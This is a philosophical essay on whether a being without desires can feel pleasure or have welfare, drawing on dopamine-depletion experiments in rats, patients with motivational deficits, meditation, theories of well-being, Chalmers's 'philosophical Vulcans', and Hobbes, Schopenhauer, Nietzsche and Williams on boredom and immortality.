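Many neuroscientists used to think that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested this idea by injecting 28 rats with a toxin that kills dopamine-carrying nerve fibres, and 10 others with a harmless fluid. Rats that lose enough dopamine can still walk, chew and swallow, but they starve next to a dish of food unless someone feeds them through a tube. The results concern the 12 rats that ate nothing on their own throughout the test period, which ended 17 days after surgery.

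The experimenters measured pleasure from the rats' faces. A rat that tastes sugar sticks out its tongue rhythmically and licks its paws, whereas one that tastes bitter quinine gapes and rubs its chin. Berridge and Robinson ran a millilitre of liquid into each rat's mouth over a minute, filmed the rat, and counted its reactions in the slowed-down footage.

The 12 rats had lost an average of 90 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74 per cent in the nucleus accumbens, two areas related to reward. They reacted to sugar about as often as the healthy rats did, and they reacted more often to stronger solutions. The eight that had lost more than 98 per cent in the neostriatum made more pleasure reactions than the healthy rats, an average of 5.9 against 3.3. Three rats had lost more than 99 per cent in both areas and still reacted normally. Three is a small number, but an earlier study,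 *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989), had found the same pattern in rats with an average loss of about 85 per cent.

The forebrain still seems to have been controlling the depleted rats' reactions, which suggests that their faces were not only reflexes. Rats make these faces even when damage has cut the forebrain off from the brainstem, so a rat might lick its paws without evaluating anything. But rats with that kind of damage can't learn to dislike a taste, and the dopamine-depleted rats could. Berridge and Robinson gave eight of them and seven healthy rats a sweet drink three times, each time followed by an injection that made them ill, and both groups began to gape at the drink. In a third experiment, diazepam, a drug that makes food more palatable to normal rats, increased the pleasure reactions of depleted and healthy rats alike.

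Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for "wanting" rewards but not for "liking" them. Wanting can also increase when liking does not. When experimenters electrically stimulate a rat's lateral hypothalamus, the rat eats avidly, but its face shows no extra pleasure and, if anything, more disgust.

Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024), a review, cites studies in which suppressing people's dopamine reduced how much they wanted rewards but not how much they liked them. It also cites patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. Some were apathetic about rewards in general, yet they gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. These ratings are valuable because rats can't report whether they enjoy sugar.

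Not all the animal evidence agrees. Rats that drink freely lick in bursts, which get shorter when the sugar is more dilute. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* describes experiments in which drugs that block one family of dopamine receptors also shortened the bursts, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. But a rat has to keep itself drinking, so shorter bursts might reflect a weaker drive rather than less pleasure. Both methods infer pleasure from behaviour. *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms* makes the same point about rodent research generally, and finds no clear result in studies that offered brain-damaged rats a choice between water and sugar water.

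Even if the rats did enjoy the sugar, the desire theory of pleasure could survive. The rats would be evidence against it if the desire that makes an experience pleasant were a disposition to seek that experience, because they seem to have lost that disposition. But "wanting", in quotation marks, is a technical term for the pull that rewards and their cues exert on behaviour, and it can occur without any conscious desire. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They insisted that both buttons gave them a placebo and they were trying them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more.

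An animal that loses a pull like that may still feel attraction. A desire theorist can say that when sugar reaches a depleted rat's tongue, the rat licks its paws because the taste attracts it. Heathwood quotes Railton's suggestion that desire is a compound of attraction and striving. If that is right, these rats may have lost only the striving, so they are poor examples of animals that want nothing.

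### Patients who do nothing unless someone asks

Some people lose nearly all of their drive after damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane first described the condition in 1981, and he and Bruno Dubois later called it auto-activation deficit. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues, 2008) recounts the first case, a 25-year-old businessman whose brain was damaged after a wasp sting. He would lie awake on his bed for hours and show no interest in anyone, but he could play bridge very well when prompted.

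According to Schmidt and colleagues, these patients typically don't complain and don't feel bored, frustrated or depressed, although they know they have changed. Some describe their minds as blank. They may react appropriately to good or bad news, but they soon return to a neutral state. Epicurus, who thought that freedom from pain is already a pleasure, would have had to call this neutral state pleasant, but the patients don't describe it that way.

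It is harder to establish what they enjoy. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a retired police officer who never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any. He ate whatever he was served with the same apparent satisfaction, whether or not it was a dish he used to like. He may have enjoyed all of it equally, or enjoyed none of it and eaten only to be polite.

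Another patient, a professor of 60, could say more. He used to start work at three in the morning, and he had loved gardening and good food. Now he ate on principle and did things because he ought to, "without any liking or enthusiasm". Habib followed him for more than seven years, and he never seemed bored or anxious in that time. Unlike the rats and the patients with Parkinson's disease, the professor appears to have lost enjoyment as well as drive. He is a little like Gosling on his way to visit his acquaintance, except that there is no walk he would rather take. He still wants some things in the behavioural sense, since he forces himself out of bed, but apparently nothing attracts him.

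Schmidt and colleagues tested whether such patients still care about rewards. They compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit and 13 unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease. Each person squeezed a grip, sometimes with a specified force and sometimes to win money, with harder squeezes winning more. The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the others did. Their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, also responded similarly to the sums on offer. But unlike the others, they didn't squeeze harder for larger sums.

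The researchers concluded that the damage had disconnected the patients' actions from their feelings about the rewards. That is plausible, though skin conductance is a rough guide to feelings, since people also sweat when they are startled or anxious. If the conclusion is right, the patients may well have kept caring even though it no longer led them to act.

So lost motivation is not proof of lost desire here either, as Mariqueo-Russell argued about depression. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with a related problem who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but can't get themselves to start. Habib also mentions a 19-year-old woman whose parents left her under an umbrella on a beach. Hours later they found her badly sunburnt, because she hadn't moved to stay in the shade. We can't tell from this whether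 she was indifferent to the sun or wished the whole time to be in the shade.

Other patients do sound indifferent. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had been keen on music before his strokes. After moving to a new flat he never set up his music system, because he "couldn't be bothered". He knew he had changed but showed little concern, and he didn't complain of low mood. Mr. M, whose case opens Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, came within seconds of drowning and told his family afterwards that he just hadn't wanted to swim any more. He also told them he didn't know what had been wrong with him, so he seems to have cared about it by then.

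Whether these people have desires depends partly on what desires are. If a desire is a disposition to act without being asked, many of them have very few. If it is a disposition to be pleased or displeased, a patient who cheers up briefly at good news still has some, and the patients who come closest to wanting nothing are those like the professor, who no longer respond with feeling. The desire theory of pleasure would predict his report, but a felt-quality theorist can explain it just as well by supposing that his strokes also damaged his ability to feel pleasure.

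### Contentment as a sense that this is enough

Contentment might suit Otto better than pleasure, because it seems to consist in wanting nothing more. *Contentment* (Cordaro, Brackett and colleagues, 2016) draws together accounts from religion, philosophy and psychology in several languages, and proposes that every experience of contentment rests on "perceived completeness", the perception that one's present situation is whole and enough. The paper is a synthesis that ends in hypotheses for other researchers to test, so it doesn't show how often people who feel this way also want nothing.

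The proposal suggests that contentment differs from the absence of desire. A stone has no unsatisfied desires, but it doesn't perceive this, so it isn't content. The patients who say their minds are blank aren't content either, unless they also see their situation as complete.

Conversely, a person can perceive her situation as complete while she has desires, even when one of them is frustrated. Ines felt that nothing was missing on the day her brother drowned, though she still wanted him to be alive.

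Someone with no desires could perceive his situation as enough by noticing that nothing is bothering him and being at peace with that. One might object that "enough" has to mean enough for some purpose, and he has none, but this kind of peace doesn't require a purpose. It is harder to say whether being at peace includes a preference for the way things are. If Otto is at peace this morning but would rather have this morning than a painful one, he is content but has a preference. If he would take either with equal calm, we can learn about his own state from his sense of completeness, but very little about the morning.

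### Tranquillity and deep absorption

Meditators may offer better evidence, since some train for years to let go of craving. Christoffersen, Škodlar and Henriksen (2022), in *Exploring tranquility*, compare descriptions of tranquil states in Buddhist, yogic, Stoic and mystical writings. They suggest that these states share a sense of presence and inner peace, with some degree of detachment and absorption. Their theoretical study is based on texts, so it is evidence of how traditions describe these states but does not measure what meditators feel.

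The descriptions differ over pleasure. In *sati*, or mindfulness, the meditator notices pleasant and unpleasant experiences without grasping at them or pushing them away, which implies that a feeling can be pleasant to someone who isn't craving it. In *upekkha*, or equanimity, a person responds neutrally to good and bad fortune. The Zen teacher Shunryu Suzuki, whom Christoffersen and colleagues quote, went further and described the complete calm of seated meditation as a state in which you do not feel anything. If he meant that literally, the calm isn't a pleasure on any of the three theories, though a tranquilist could still count it as perfect.

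The deepest states described in the yogic texts are absorptions called *samadhi*. A yogi first practises concentration by returning her attention to one object, such as the breath, whenever it wanders. In the next stage, her attention stops wandering. She may then pass through levels of *samadhi*, which the texts associate with ecstasy and bliss. In the last level, she no longer meditates on any object.

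If such bliss occurs without desire, it is a counterexample to the desire theory of pleasure. A felt-quality theorist can accept the description as it stands. A desire theorist has to say that the yogi is attracted to the bliss itself, even though she isn't craving it or thinking about it. She can be attracted to it without craving it, because a craving, as Gloor defined it, is a need for one's experience to change, and being attracted to one's current experience involves no such need. But the desire theorist would need evidence of the attraction besides the pleasantness of the experience, or the theory would explain nothing about this case. The yogi might be able to provide it by saying whether the state appealed to her, although only afterwards and from memory.

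Meditators also keep many desires that they aren't thinking about. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that Buddhists cultivate equanimity alongside loving-kindness and compassion, and they cite the scholar Bhikkhu Bodhi's view that equanimity is not indifference to other people. Suppose someone interrupted a meditator's absorption to tell her that her son was hurt. She would presumably go to him, and it would be odd to say that she had only just begun to want him to be safe. She had that desire even while she was absorbed in bliss and nothing seemed to be missing.

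## Can anything be good for a being that does not care about it?

On an objective list theory, Otto may be doing quite well this morning even if he wants nothing and feels nothing. According to Lauinger's *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, these theories list basic goods, such as knowledge, accomplishment, friendship, health, pleasure and aesthetic experience, and particular things benefit someone by being instances of those goods. A baby accomplishes something by learning to walk, and Otto did so by finishing his boat. The theory can therefore explain why different things benefit different people without appealing to their desires.

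### What a being without desires can have

Otto can be healthy and know things without wanting to, but some other goods on the list probably aren't open to him. *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status* cites Guy Fletcher's view that nobody could have the goods on the list while remaining wholly indifferent to them, which fits friendship and achievement well. Otto's daughter loves him, but he probably can't be her friend, because friends wish each other well and he has no wishes. An objectivist could list being loved as a separate good, since it seems good for babies, who aren't yet anyone's friend.

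Achievement requires an aim. Otto had one when he built the boat, so the boat was an achievement and may still count when we assess his whole life. But he can't achieve anything new until he aims at something. Autonomy, which some theorists add to the list, raises the same difficulty, because a man with no aims has very little to decide.

Perfectionists would ask how far Otto is developing and using his human capacities. If he finds himself working out why a hull floats, he is using his theoretical reason but not his practical reason, the capacity to form aims and carry them out. David Brink, whom Lauinger quotes, thinks it very bad for a person with ordinary capacities to lead a simple, one-dimensional life without challenge or growth, even if she would choose that life after ideal deliberation. On this view, a long run of mornings like this one would be bad for Otto even though nothing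 in them frustrates him.

So objectivists can give a being without desires a fairly rich but lopsided welfare profile. It is also unclear whether the goods in that profile are good *for* the being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for Aristotle, who argued that the human good lies in exercising reason well. Someone could agree that a good example of a human being does this, and still deny that doing it is best for him. Smithies makes a similar point about knowledge, which might be valuable as knowledge without benefiting the knower. He doubts that random trivia does him any good unless it satisfies his curiosity or some other desire. Otto's knowledge of boats isn't trivia, but he has no curiosity for it to satisfy.

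An objectivist could reply with Stephen Darwall's suggestion that what is good for someone is what we ought to want for their sake, insofar as we care about them. Otto's daughter wants him to be healthy and keep his skills, and she would still want this if he stopped caring. The suggestion can therefore explain why these things are good for Otto without appealing to what he wants. But much of what she wants for him may be that he start to care again.

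### The objection from alienation

Peter Railton thought that what is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". He wrote that denying this would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this requirement the resonance constraint, or internalism about welfare. Connie Rosati, who defends a version of it, reports that many people take it to mean that what is good for someone must be able to motivate her.

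We tell people that something is good for them whether they like it or not. Lauinger answers that we usually mean it will help them get something else they want. A patient who hates her medicine still benefits from it because it makes her healthy, and she wants to be healthy. This answer works for most patients, but not for Otto, who doesn't want to be healthy either.

Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, supports the constraint with the case of Samia, a newspaper writer whose friends say that writing is good for her in itself. Writing gives her no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained. She doesn't think it is important, and she does it only to earn a living. This makes her friends very hard to believe. But the case is persuasive partly because writing makes Samia miserable, whereas Otto is merely indifferent to his health. If Samia felt nothing about writing, her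 friends would still seem wrong, though less obviously so. If we replaced writing with health, many people would side with the friends.

Given Railton's qualification, knowledge could be good for Otto now, since he might find it attractive if he were fully rational and aware. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, is inclined to reject the constraint, but he adds that even a creature that experiences only occasional brightness might find this attractive if it were rational enough. But the more we have to change a being to get this result, the less we learn about that being from it. In Lauinger's example, a trusting man's wife is having an affair with his best friend. If the man were fully informed, he might become guarded and want things that he would hate as he is now. A theory that relied on those wants could leave him alienated from his own good.

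*The new internalism about prudential value* (2024) argues more generally that no existing formulation of internalism guarantees that people are not alienated from what is good for them. In *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, Sarch (2009) argues that all five of Rosati's arguments for the internalist constraint fail. He also thinks that a life without any pleasure or pain can be worth living to some extent if it is particularly successful. That seems plausible, but a successful life needs projects, so his example doesn't show that anything is good for someone who has none.

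Even if we accept the constraint, it may still be possible to help Otto. On Hawkins's view, a person must respond positively to something she already has for it to be good for her, but a good she could have need not motivate her yet. Her best option may be one whose value she can't see. If Otto would enjoy birdsong once he started listening, then getting him to listen could be good for him, even though the idea doesn't appeal to him now.

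### Requiring both value and a favourable attitude

Hybrid theories combine the two ideas. Something is good for a person only if it is objectively valuable and she has a favourable attitude towards it. If $O(x)$ means that $x$ has objective value and $F_S(x)$ that $S$ has the right attitude towards it, then

$$x \text{ is good in itself for } S \;\leftrightarrow\; O(x) \land F_S(x).$$

The first condition excludes worthless objects of desire, such as the suffering of a harmless rival, and the second excludes goods that the person does not care about. In Lauinger's version, the required attitude is desire, but the person only needs to want the basic good, not the particular instance of it. For example, if you want aesthetic experience, hearing a beautiful song is good for you even if you didn't know the song existed.

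Some people might not want a basic good. If a woman has no desire for health, a hybrid theory of this kind implies that health is no part of her welfare, which objectivists find absurd. Lauinger replies to this objection in two steps.

First, he argues that such people are very rare. Nearly everyone spends a lot of time pursuing particular instances of health, friendship and accomplishment, and the best explanation is that people have built-in, lasting desires for these goods. A recluse may want friends but fear that they will hurt her. A depressed student who stays in bed may want to accomplish something but find every movement painful and expect to fail. A woman with anorexia wants to be very thin, but she also wants to be within the healthy range and mistakenly believes that she is.

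These explanations are plausible, and they fit the evidence that depression often leaves people's desires in place. Lauinger also refuses to consider cases without good evidence that they could occur in a world like ours, so he might set Otto aside. That would be risky, because Habib's professor, who had lost all enthusiasm, was a real patient and comes fairly close to having none of these desires.

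Lauinger's second step concerns the few people who really do lack one of these desires. He thinks some severely autistic people have no appreciable desire for friendship, but that they are also unable to take part in it, so it is not part of their welfare. We should be careful with this example, because an observer can easily mistake difficulty in making friends for a lack of interest. Lauinger himself points out that many autistic people say they want friends. In any case, the argument doesn't apply to Otto's health, because he is able to be healthy, and is healthy, but doesn't desire it.

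A hybrid theorist therefore has to accept that Otto's health does him no good in itself this morning. That may be tolerable, because his health is still useful, as he will need it if he starts to want things again. If he went deaf today, he would lose nothing he now cares about, but he would never hear the birdsong he might have come to love.

### Can another attitude take the place of desire?

The favourable attitude need not be desire. Lauinger mentions that Robert Adams appeals to enjoyment and Darwall to appreciation. Hawkins allows any positive response, including sensations, feelings and evaluative attitudes, as long as it is at least partly conscious. The response need not be constant. Someone who values a long friendship can be thinking about something else, but she should have positive thoughts about it from time to time. For good things she doesn't know about, it is enough that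 she would respond positively if she did.

Whether enjoyment is possible without desire depends on the nature of pleasure, but appreciation seems more likely to be possible without it. The sage at the canyon appreciated its beauty without wanting anything from it or for it. On a hybrid theory that requires appreciation, seeing the canyon could be good for her. If Otto looks at his boat and is struck by how well he made it, his skill could be good for him too.

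Merely *judging* that something is good seems too weak. The depressed visitor to the same canyon could believe that it was beautiful and still be alienated from it. Requiring such a judgement also risks circularity. If health is good for Otto only when he judges that it is good for him, his judgement makes itself true, and it is hard to see what he could base it on. He could avoid the circle by judging only that health is valuable in general, but people can judge many things valuable, such as other people's talents, without benefiting from them.

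### Philosophical Vulcans

Chalmers describes conscious beings who perceive, think and act but have no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. He calls them philosophical Vulcans, after Spock's people in *Star Trek*. They may still pursue goals, such as advancing science or helping those around them, because they judge these goals important. He thinks similar beings could exist outside fiction, because artificial systems might have conscious perceptions and thoughts before they have any feelings.

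Tamar and Noam are two imaginary Vulcans who have never felt pleased or sorry about anything. Tamar is an astronomer who thinks it important to map a comet's orbit, and she works at it every night until she succeeds. Noam sees the same sky and comes to understand the orbit as well as she does, but he has no goals, and thoughts about the comet simply occur to him.

Noam is harder to imagine than he first seems, because thinking about a comet seems to involve some interest in it. Chalmers discusses "pure thinkers", who think about mathematics or philosophy without any feeling or motivation, but he says it isn't clear whether a being could have a brute disposition to think without any desire to. Kant was more confident, writing that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know all objects without being moved by them, so that "everything would be the same to them". If he was right,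 Noam is possible but Tamar is not.

If we grant that both are possible, the theories give these verdicts about what is good in itself for each of them.

| Theory | Tamar, who has goals | Noam, who has none |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | nothing | nothing |
| Desire theory, counting behavioural desires | mapping the orbit | nothing |
| Desire theory, counting only attraction | nothing | nothing |
| Objective list | knowledge and achievement | knowledge |
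| Perfectionism | using theoretical and practical reason | using theoretical reason |
| Hybrid theory requiring desire | knowledge and achievement, if she wants them for their own sake | nothing |
| Hybrid theory requiring enjoyment | nothing | nothing |
| Hybrid theory accepting judgements of value | knowledge and achievement | knowledge, if he judges it valuable |

The main dispute about Tamar is whether her goals are the kind that matter. Smithies holds that a desire gives someone a reason to act only if it disposes them to feel pleasure or displeasure, and he compares goals without feeling to the urge to turn on radios that Quinn's man has. Chalmers replies that Tamar, unlike Quinn's man, works on the comet because she believes astronomy is important. Smithies thinks such a belief can only pass on reasons she already had. Chalmers answers that we could say the same of beliefs about mathematics,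 which we don't usually expect feelings to justify.

Chalmers seems right that Tamar has a reason to map the orbit, but it may not be a reason of self-interest. If astronomy is important, her success is good for astronomy, and someone else's success would have been just as good. To show that it is also good for *her*, we need a theory of welfare that counts goals pursued without feeling, and the two sides disagree about whether such goals count. Heathwood's perfectly cool chess player raised the same problem, although it lacked Tamar's belief that what she does is worth doing.

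Chalmers mostly asks whether Vulcans have moral status, that is, whether they matter morally for their own sake. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for convenience, though nothing is good or bad for a rainforest in the relevant sense. Chalmers answers that killing a Vulcan would be just as wrong even if it affected no other being with moral status.

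In a 2023 discussion that Chalmers answers, Luke Roelofs proposed a middle position on which a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it, whether or not they involve feeling. Tamar would then qualify, but Noam would not. Chalmers finds this position more reasonable than requiring feelings, but still probably too narrow, because he thinks it would be a very serious wrong to kill a pure thinker. Smithies would exclude both Tamar and Noam. He imagines the Blob, which drifts along the ocean floor and perceives and thinks, but is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. He thinks we can't benefit the Blob by moving red things into its view or harm it by taking them away.

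Someone can believe that Vulcans matter morally without believing that anything in their present lives is good for them. Chappell (*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status*, 2020) thinks that their welfare is "stuck at zero" as long as they remain Vulcans, but that we would have strong reasons, for their sake, to give them feelings. Noam could look forward to that future as his own, whereas a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but has no consciousness, could not. Chappell thinks a zombie has no welfare at all, because there is nobody there to benefit.

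van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, also concludes that such beings are at zero. He argues that if there is something it is like to be Noam, we can ask how good it is to be him, and the answer is that it is neutral. This conflicts with the suggestion that a being has a welfare level only if it has the capacity for goods or evils. In his example, a woman called El must stay awake during an operation. She can take a drug that stops her from feeling anything good or bad, or surgeons can remove the parts of her brain that produce such feelings and put them back afterwards. Her experience would be the same either way. But if her status depended on an internal capacity, she would keep it with the drug and lose it with the surgery.

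El's case shows that it would be odd to attach so much importance to where a piece of her brain is for an hour. But El will soon have feelings again, and she presumably has desires throughout. Noam has never had either, so her case doesn't settle whether his welfare is at zero or he has no level of welfare. Smithies can accept that Noam's experience is neutral and deny that this gives him a level of welfare, just as a stone's lack of pain doesn't give it one.

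### The welfare of a perfect being

Religious and philosophical traditions often describe a perfect being as lacking nothing. Nothing can benefit such a being if its welfare would be the highest possible whatever happened. But a being that had every good and could lose some of them would benefit from anything that prevented the loss, so a perfect being must also be secure, as Augustine thought the blessed must be.

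A perfect being could still have welfare, like Lee's creature Happy but at a much higher level. Whether it does depends on what its perfection includes. Epicurus's gods enjoy a happiness that nothing could increase, so a hedonist can call them supremely well off. The gods that Socrates imagines in the *Philebus* feel neither joy nor its opposite, so a hedonist would have to put their welfare at zero. A desire theorist would rank a perfect being very highly if it had many strong desires, all satisfied, but would assign it no positive welfare if it wanted nothing.

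Objective list theorists can say that a perfect being has complete knowledge, but they have more trouble with achievement. Achieving something usually means reaching an aim one hadn't yet reached, and a being that never lacked anything would have no such aim. The trouble isn't about effort, since, as Lauinger points out, great athletes perform some of their feats effortlessly. A perfectionist can avoid the problem with achievement by judging each being by its own nature, so that a god is no worse off for lacking achievements.

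For a hybrid theorist, having every good makes the being well off only if it also loves, enjoys or appreciates what it has. It could be supremely well off without longing for anything if its will were at rest in what it has, as Aquinas described. If it were indifferent to its own perfection, a hybrid theorist would have to say it was no better off than Noam.

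## Would a mind with everything it wanted be bored or without purpose?

A perfect being might be content with what it has, but Thomas Hobbes thought that no living person could be. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651), he defined felicity, or happiness in this life, as continual success in getting the things one desires at different times. He thought lasting tranquillity was impossible because life is motion and can never be without desire, fear or sensation. In chapter 11, he called felicity "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another". He wrote that a man whose desires have ended can no more live than a man whose senses have stopped.

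Hobbes's argument from motion, which would rule out Otto's desireless morning, is weak because Hobbes himself distinguished two kinds of motion in animals. Vital motions, such as the pulse and breathing, need no help from the imagination. Voluntary motions, such as walking and speaking, begin with a thought of where to go or what to do, and desire is their small beginning inside the body. So a body could apparently keep up its vital motions without desiring anything. The patients who lie still for hours without feeling bored come fairly close to this.

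Hobbes had a better argument in chapter 11. He argued that people want to be sure of satisfying their future desires, not just to enjoy a thing once. He thought this was why everyone has a restless desire for power, which ends only in death. A man may be content with moderate power and still need more of it to protect what he has. This explains much striving, but only where people can lose what they have. Someone as secure as Augustine's blessed would have no such reason to keep striving. Hobbes added that kings who have secured their power go on to want other things, such as fame, ease or flattery. That may be true of most kings, but it doesn't show that every mind must be like theirs.

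His remarks on love also soften the claim. He held that desire and love are the same thing, except that "desire" implies that its object is absent and "love" usually implies that it is present. A man who had everything he loved could therefore have saturated preferences and still keep the attitude that Hobbes thought life requires. Hobbes was also speaking only of this life. He thought nobody could know what happiness God has prepared for the devout until they enjoy it.

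### Schopenhauer's pendulum

Arthur Schopenhauer thought getting what we want was as bad as striving for it. In *The World As Will And Idea* (1818), he argued that all willing comes from need and therefore from pain, but that we feel a terrible emptiness if we satisfy our desires too easily and no new ones replace them. He believed life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom. He thought this explained why people who had put all the pain in hell had nothing left for heaven except boredom.

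Schopenhauer thought boredom was a serious form of suffering. He reported that the Philadelphia prison system, which punished people with only solitary confinement and idleness, had driven some of them to suicide. He also observed that people who have escaped poverty and worry often become a burden to themselves and are glad of every hour they get through. He thought the happiest ordinary life was one in which satisfaction follows desire neither too quickly nor too slowly.

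Hassan, in *Striving as Suffering*, sets out the argument in steps.

1. People constantly strive to satisfy their desires.
2. The dissatisfaction involved in striving is painful.
3. When people satisfy their desires, the pleasure is brief and they become prone to boredom.
4. Boredom is painful too.
5. People escape boredom only by striving again.
6. So suffering is the fundamental feature of human experience.

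Critics have mostly attacked the second step. A marathon runner could reach the finish by taxi, but then she would miss what she enjoys about the race. Schopenhauer himself wrote elsewhere that overcoming obstacles is the full enjoyment of our existence. Hassan finds it more plausible that striving hurts when it goes on too long. Someone working extra shifts to buy a Ferrari may enjoy looking forward to it for months before becoming frustrated. If only prolonged striving is painful, Schopenhauer needs evidence about how often people strive for too long, and he can't get that from the nature of desire alone.

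Fox, in *All Desire is Aversion*, argues that Schopenhauer had a general defence of the claim that wanting always involves some distress. Some desires, such as hunger, push us away from a state that feels bad. Schopenhauer tried to show that all desires are like this, and that nothing ever simply attracts us. But some cases are hard to fit to this pattern. Someone can want free beer on a train without minding that there isn't any, and a marathon runner needn't have been unhappy before she thought of running.

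### Could Otto be bored?

Boredom, the other half of the dilemma, matters more for a being that has everything it wants. It feels like frustration, as though something were still missing. But Schopenhauer thought boredom arises when all our particular desires have been satisfied, so it is unclear what could be frustrated.

Reginster (2007), in *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, finds an answer in Schopenhauer's description of boredom as an empty longing. A bored person wants something to want, and anything that interests her will do. Reginster concludes that, on Schopenhauer's view, people can never satisfy all their desires at once. A thirsty woman's desire for water is frustrated. Once she has drunk enough, she no longer wants water, and if nothing else appeals to her, her desire to have a desire is frustrated instead.

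This makes complete fulfilment impossible only if satisfied desires always disappear. Thirst does, but a preference can continue after it is satisfied. Suppose a boatbuilder wants to have something he cares about, and he still cares about the boat he has finished. That desire and his desire to have the boat are then both satisfied. Schopenhauer would deny that this is possible, because he thought all human desires were like thirst. Reginster points out that if anything were good in itself, in Schopenhauer's sense, we would still desire it after we got it, and having it could fulfil us. So Schopenhauer's pendulum depends on a version of the death-of-desire principle, and people's lasting affection for their friends and children is evidence against that principle.

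If boredom is a frustrated desire to desire, Otto can't be bored, because he doesn't want a second boat and doesn't want to want one. A mind with saturated preferences can't be bored either, because a wish for something new to care about would itself be an unsatisfied preference.

Reginster suggests instead that boredom is the frustration of a desire for *challenging activity*. Prisoners get bored even though they badly want to get out, so boredom can't just be a lack of things to want. On his account, they are bored because they can do nothing about their desire to be free. The account also explains why people get bored when they have plenty to do but find it too easy, and how someone could tire of a real achievement, such as a book she still thinks is good, once it gives her nothing more to do.

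The correction doesn't change Otto's case, since he has no desire for a challenge. Boredom may sometimes be just a dull, heavy feeling that involves no desire, and if so, Otto could have it. But he wouldn't look for a distraction or wish the feeling would stop, so he would lack most of what makes boredom unpleasant.

Schopenhauer thought a person could escape the swing between pain and boredom by giving up all willing, as some ascetics try to, and so reach a contentment that nothing can disturb. He called this the highest good, but only figuratively. Reginster reads him as treating it as a substitute for happiness, because it is merely the absence of misery. Schopenhauer's main objection to wanting nothing was therefore that it falls short of real fulfilment, not that it would be boring.

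### Wanting the struggle

On Reginster's reading, Friedrich Nietzsche thought that people want to overcome resistance, and that this desire makes complete fulfilment undesirable as well as impossible. Reginster identifies it with Nietzsche's "will to power", which many readers take to be a desire to dominate others. Someone who merely wanted control would be pleased if everyone gave way at once, but someone who wanted to overcome resistance would be disappointed.

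The will to power depends on another desire, because a hard puzzle offers resistance only to someone who wants to solve it. A chess player with a will to power wants to win and also wants winning to be difficult. She never has everything she wants, because during a close game she has the struggle but hasn't won, and once she wins, the struggle is over and she needs another opponent.

She may still be having a wonderful time. Callicles would have understood her, since he preferred filling the jars to having them full. If most people are like her, then complete fulfilment is the wrong aim for them, and a good afternoon may require one frustrated desire. But her case shows only what would be bad for her, not that a mind without her taste for struggle is badly off. If she lost that taste, she would no longer mind an easy life.

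So anyone who still thinks Otto's life has gone wrong has to find a fault in it that he doesn't feel. Perhaps he has no reason to go on living, or perhaps a life without purposes lacks something good.

### A reason to go on living

Bernard Williams took up the first suggestion in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), an essay on death and immortality. Someone wondering whether to go on living may want to have dinner tonight, but only on the assumption that he will be alive to be hungry, so that desire can't help him decide. If he also wants to finish a book, and that desire doesn't depend on assuming he will be alive, it gives him a reason to stay alive, because otherwise he won't finish it. Williams called desires like this *categorical*.

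*Williams on immortality*, a set of Pomona College course notes, distinguishes categorical desires from others by what it takes to satisfy them. Some desires can be resolved either by achieving their aim or by getting rid of the desire, but a categorical desire can be resolved only by achieving its aim. Death would end a man's hunger, as eating would, but it would not fulfil his desire to finish his book. Williams concluded that death is bad for people who have categorical desires, and that the Epicureans were wrong to say it is nothing to us.

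Otto has no categorical desires this morning, so none of his desires gives him a reason to live until tomorrow or a reason to die. The boatbuilder who refused to swap his boat for firewood has no plans, but he has a reason to live if he wants to go on sailing with his daughter and doesn't want this merely on the assumption that he will be alive. Someone who has everything they want can still have such a reason, provided they want what they have to continue.

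If Otto could come to love birdsong, and this would be good for him, his future may give him a reason to live that his present desires do not. Williams's argument covers only reasons that come from what a person already wants.

Williams also argued that categorical desires would eventually run out. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years, and she has become bored, cold and indifferent. In the end she refuses to take it again, and dies. Williams thought her boredom was not just bad luck, because if her character stays the same, everything that could interest her will eventually have happened to her. New things might interest her if her character changes enough, but then it is unclear why the person she is now should look forward to that life.

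John Martin Fischer's *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) gave a strong reply by distinguishing pleasures that exhaust themselves from repeatable ones. A woman who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may have no wish to do it again. But people return to good meals, music, sex and prayer throughout their lives and enjoy them no less, as long as they leave enough time in between. Elina could hear a favourite quartet every few years for ever without needing a new character.

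A defender of Williams could say that the listener would want to hear the quartet only if she were going to be alive anyway. That may be true of some repeatable pleasures, such as eating when hungry. But someone who is ill and tired may want to live until the spring to hear the blackbirds again, and that desire is as categorical as wanting to finish a book. So some people would probably become like Elina and others wouldn't, depending on how much of their pleasure comes from doing things for the first time.

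Elina seems to suffer from both boredom and indifference, but they are separate misfortunes. While she is bored, she still wants something to interest her. If she became completely indifferent, she would no longer be bored and would lose her reason for refusing the elixir.

### Activities without a finishing line

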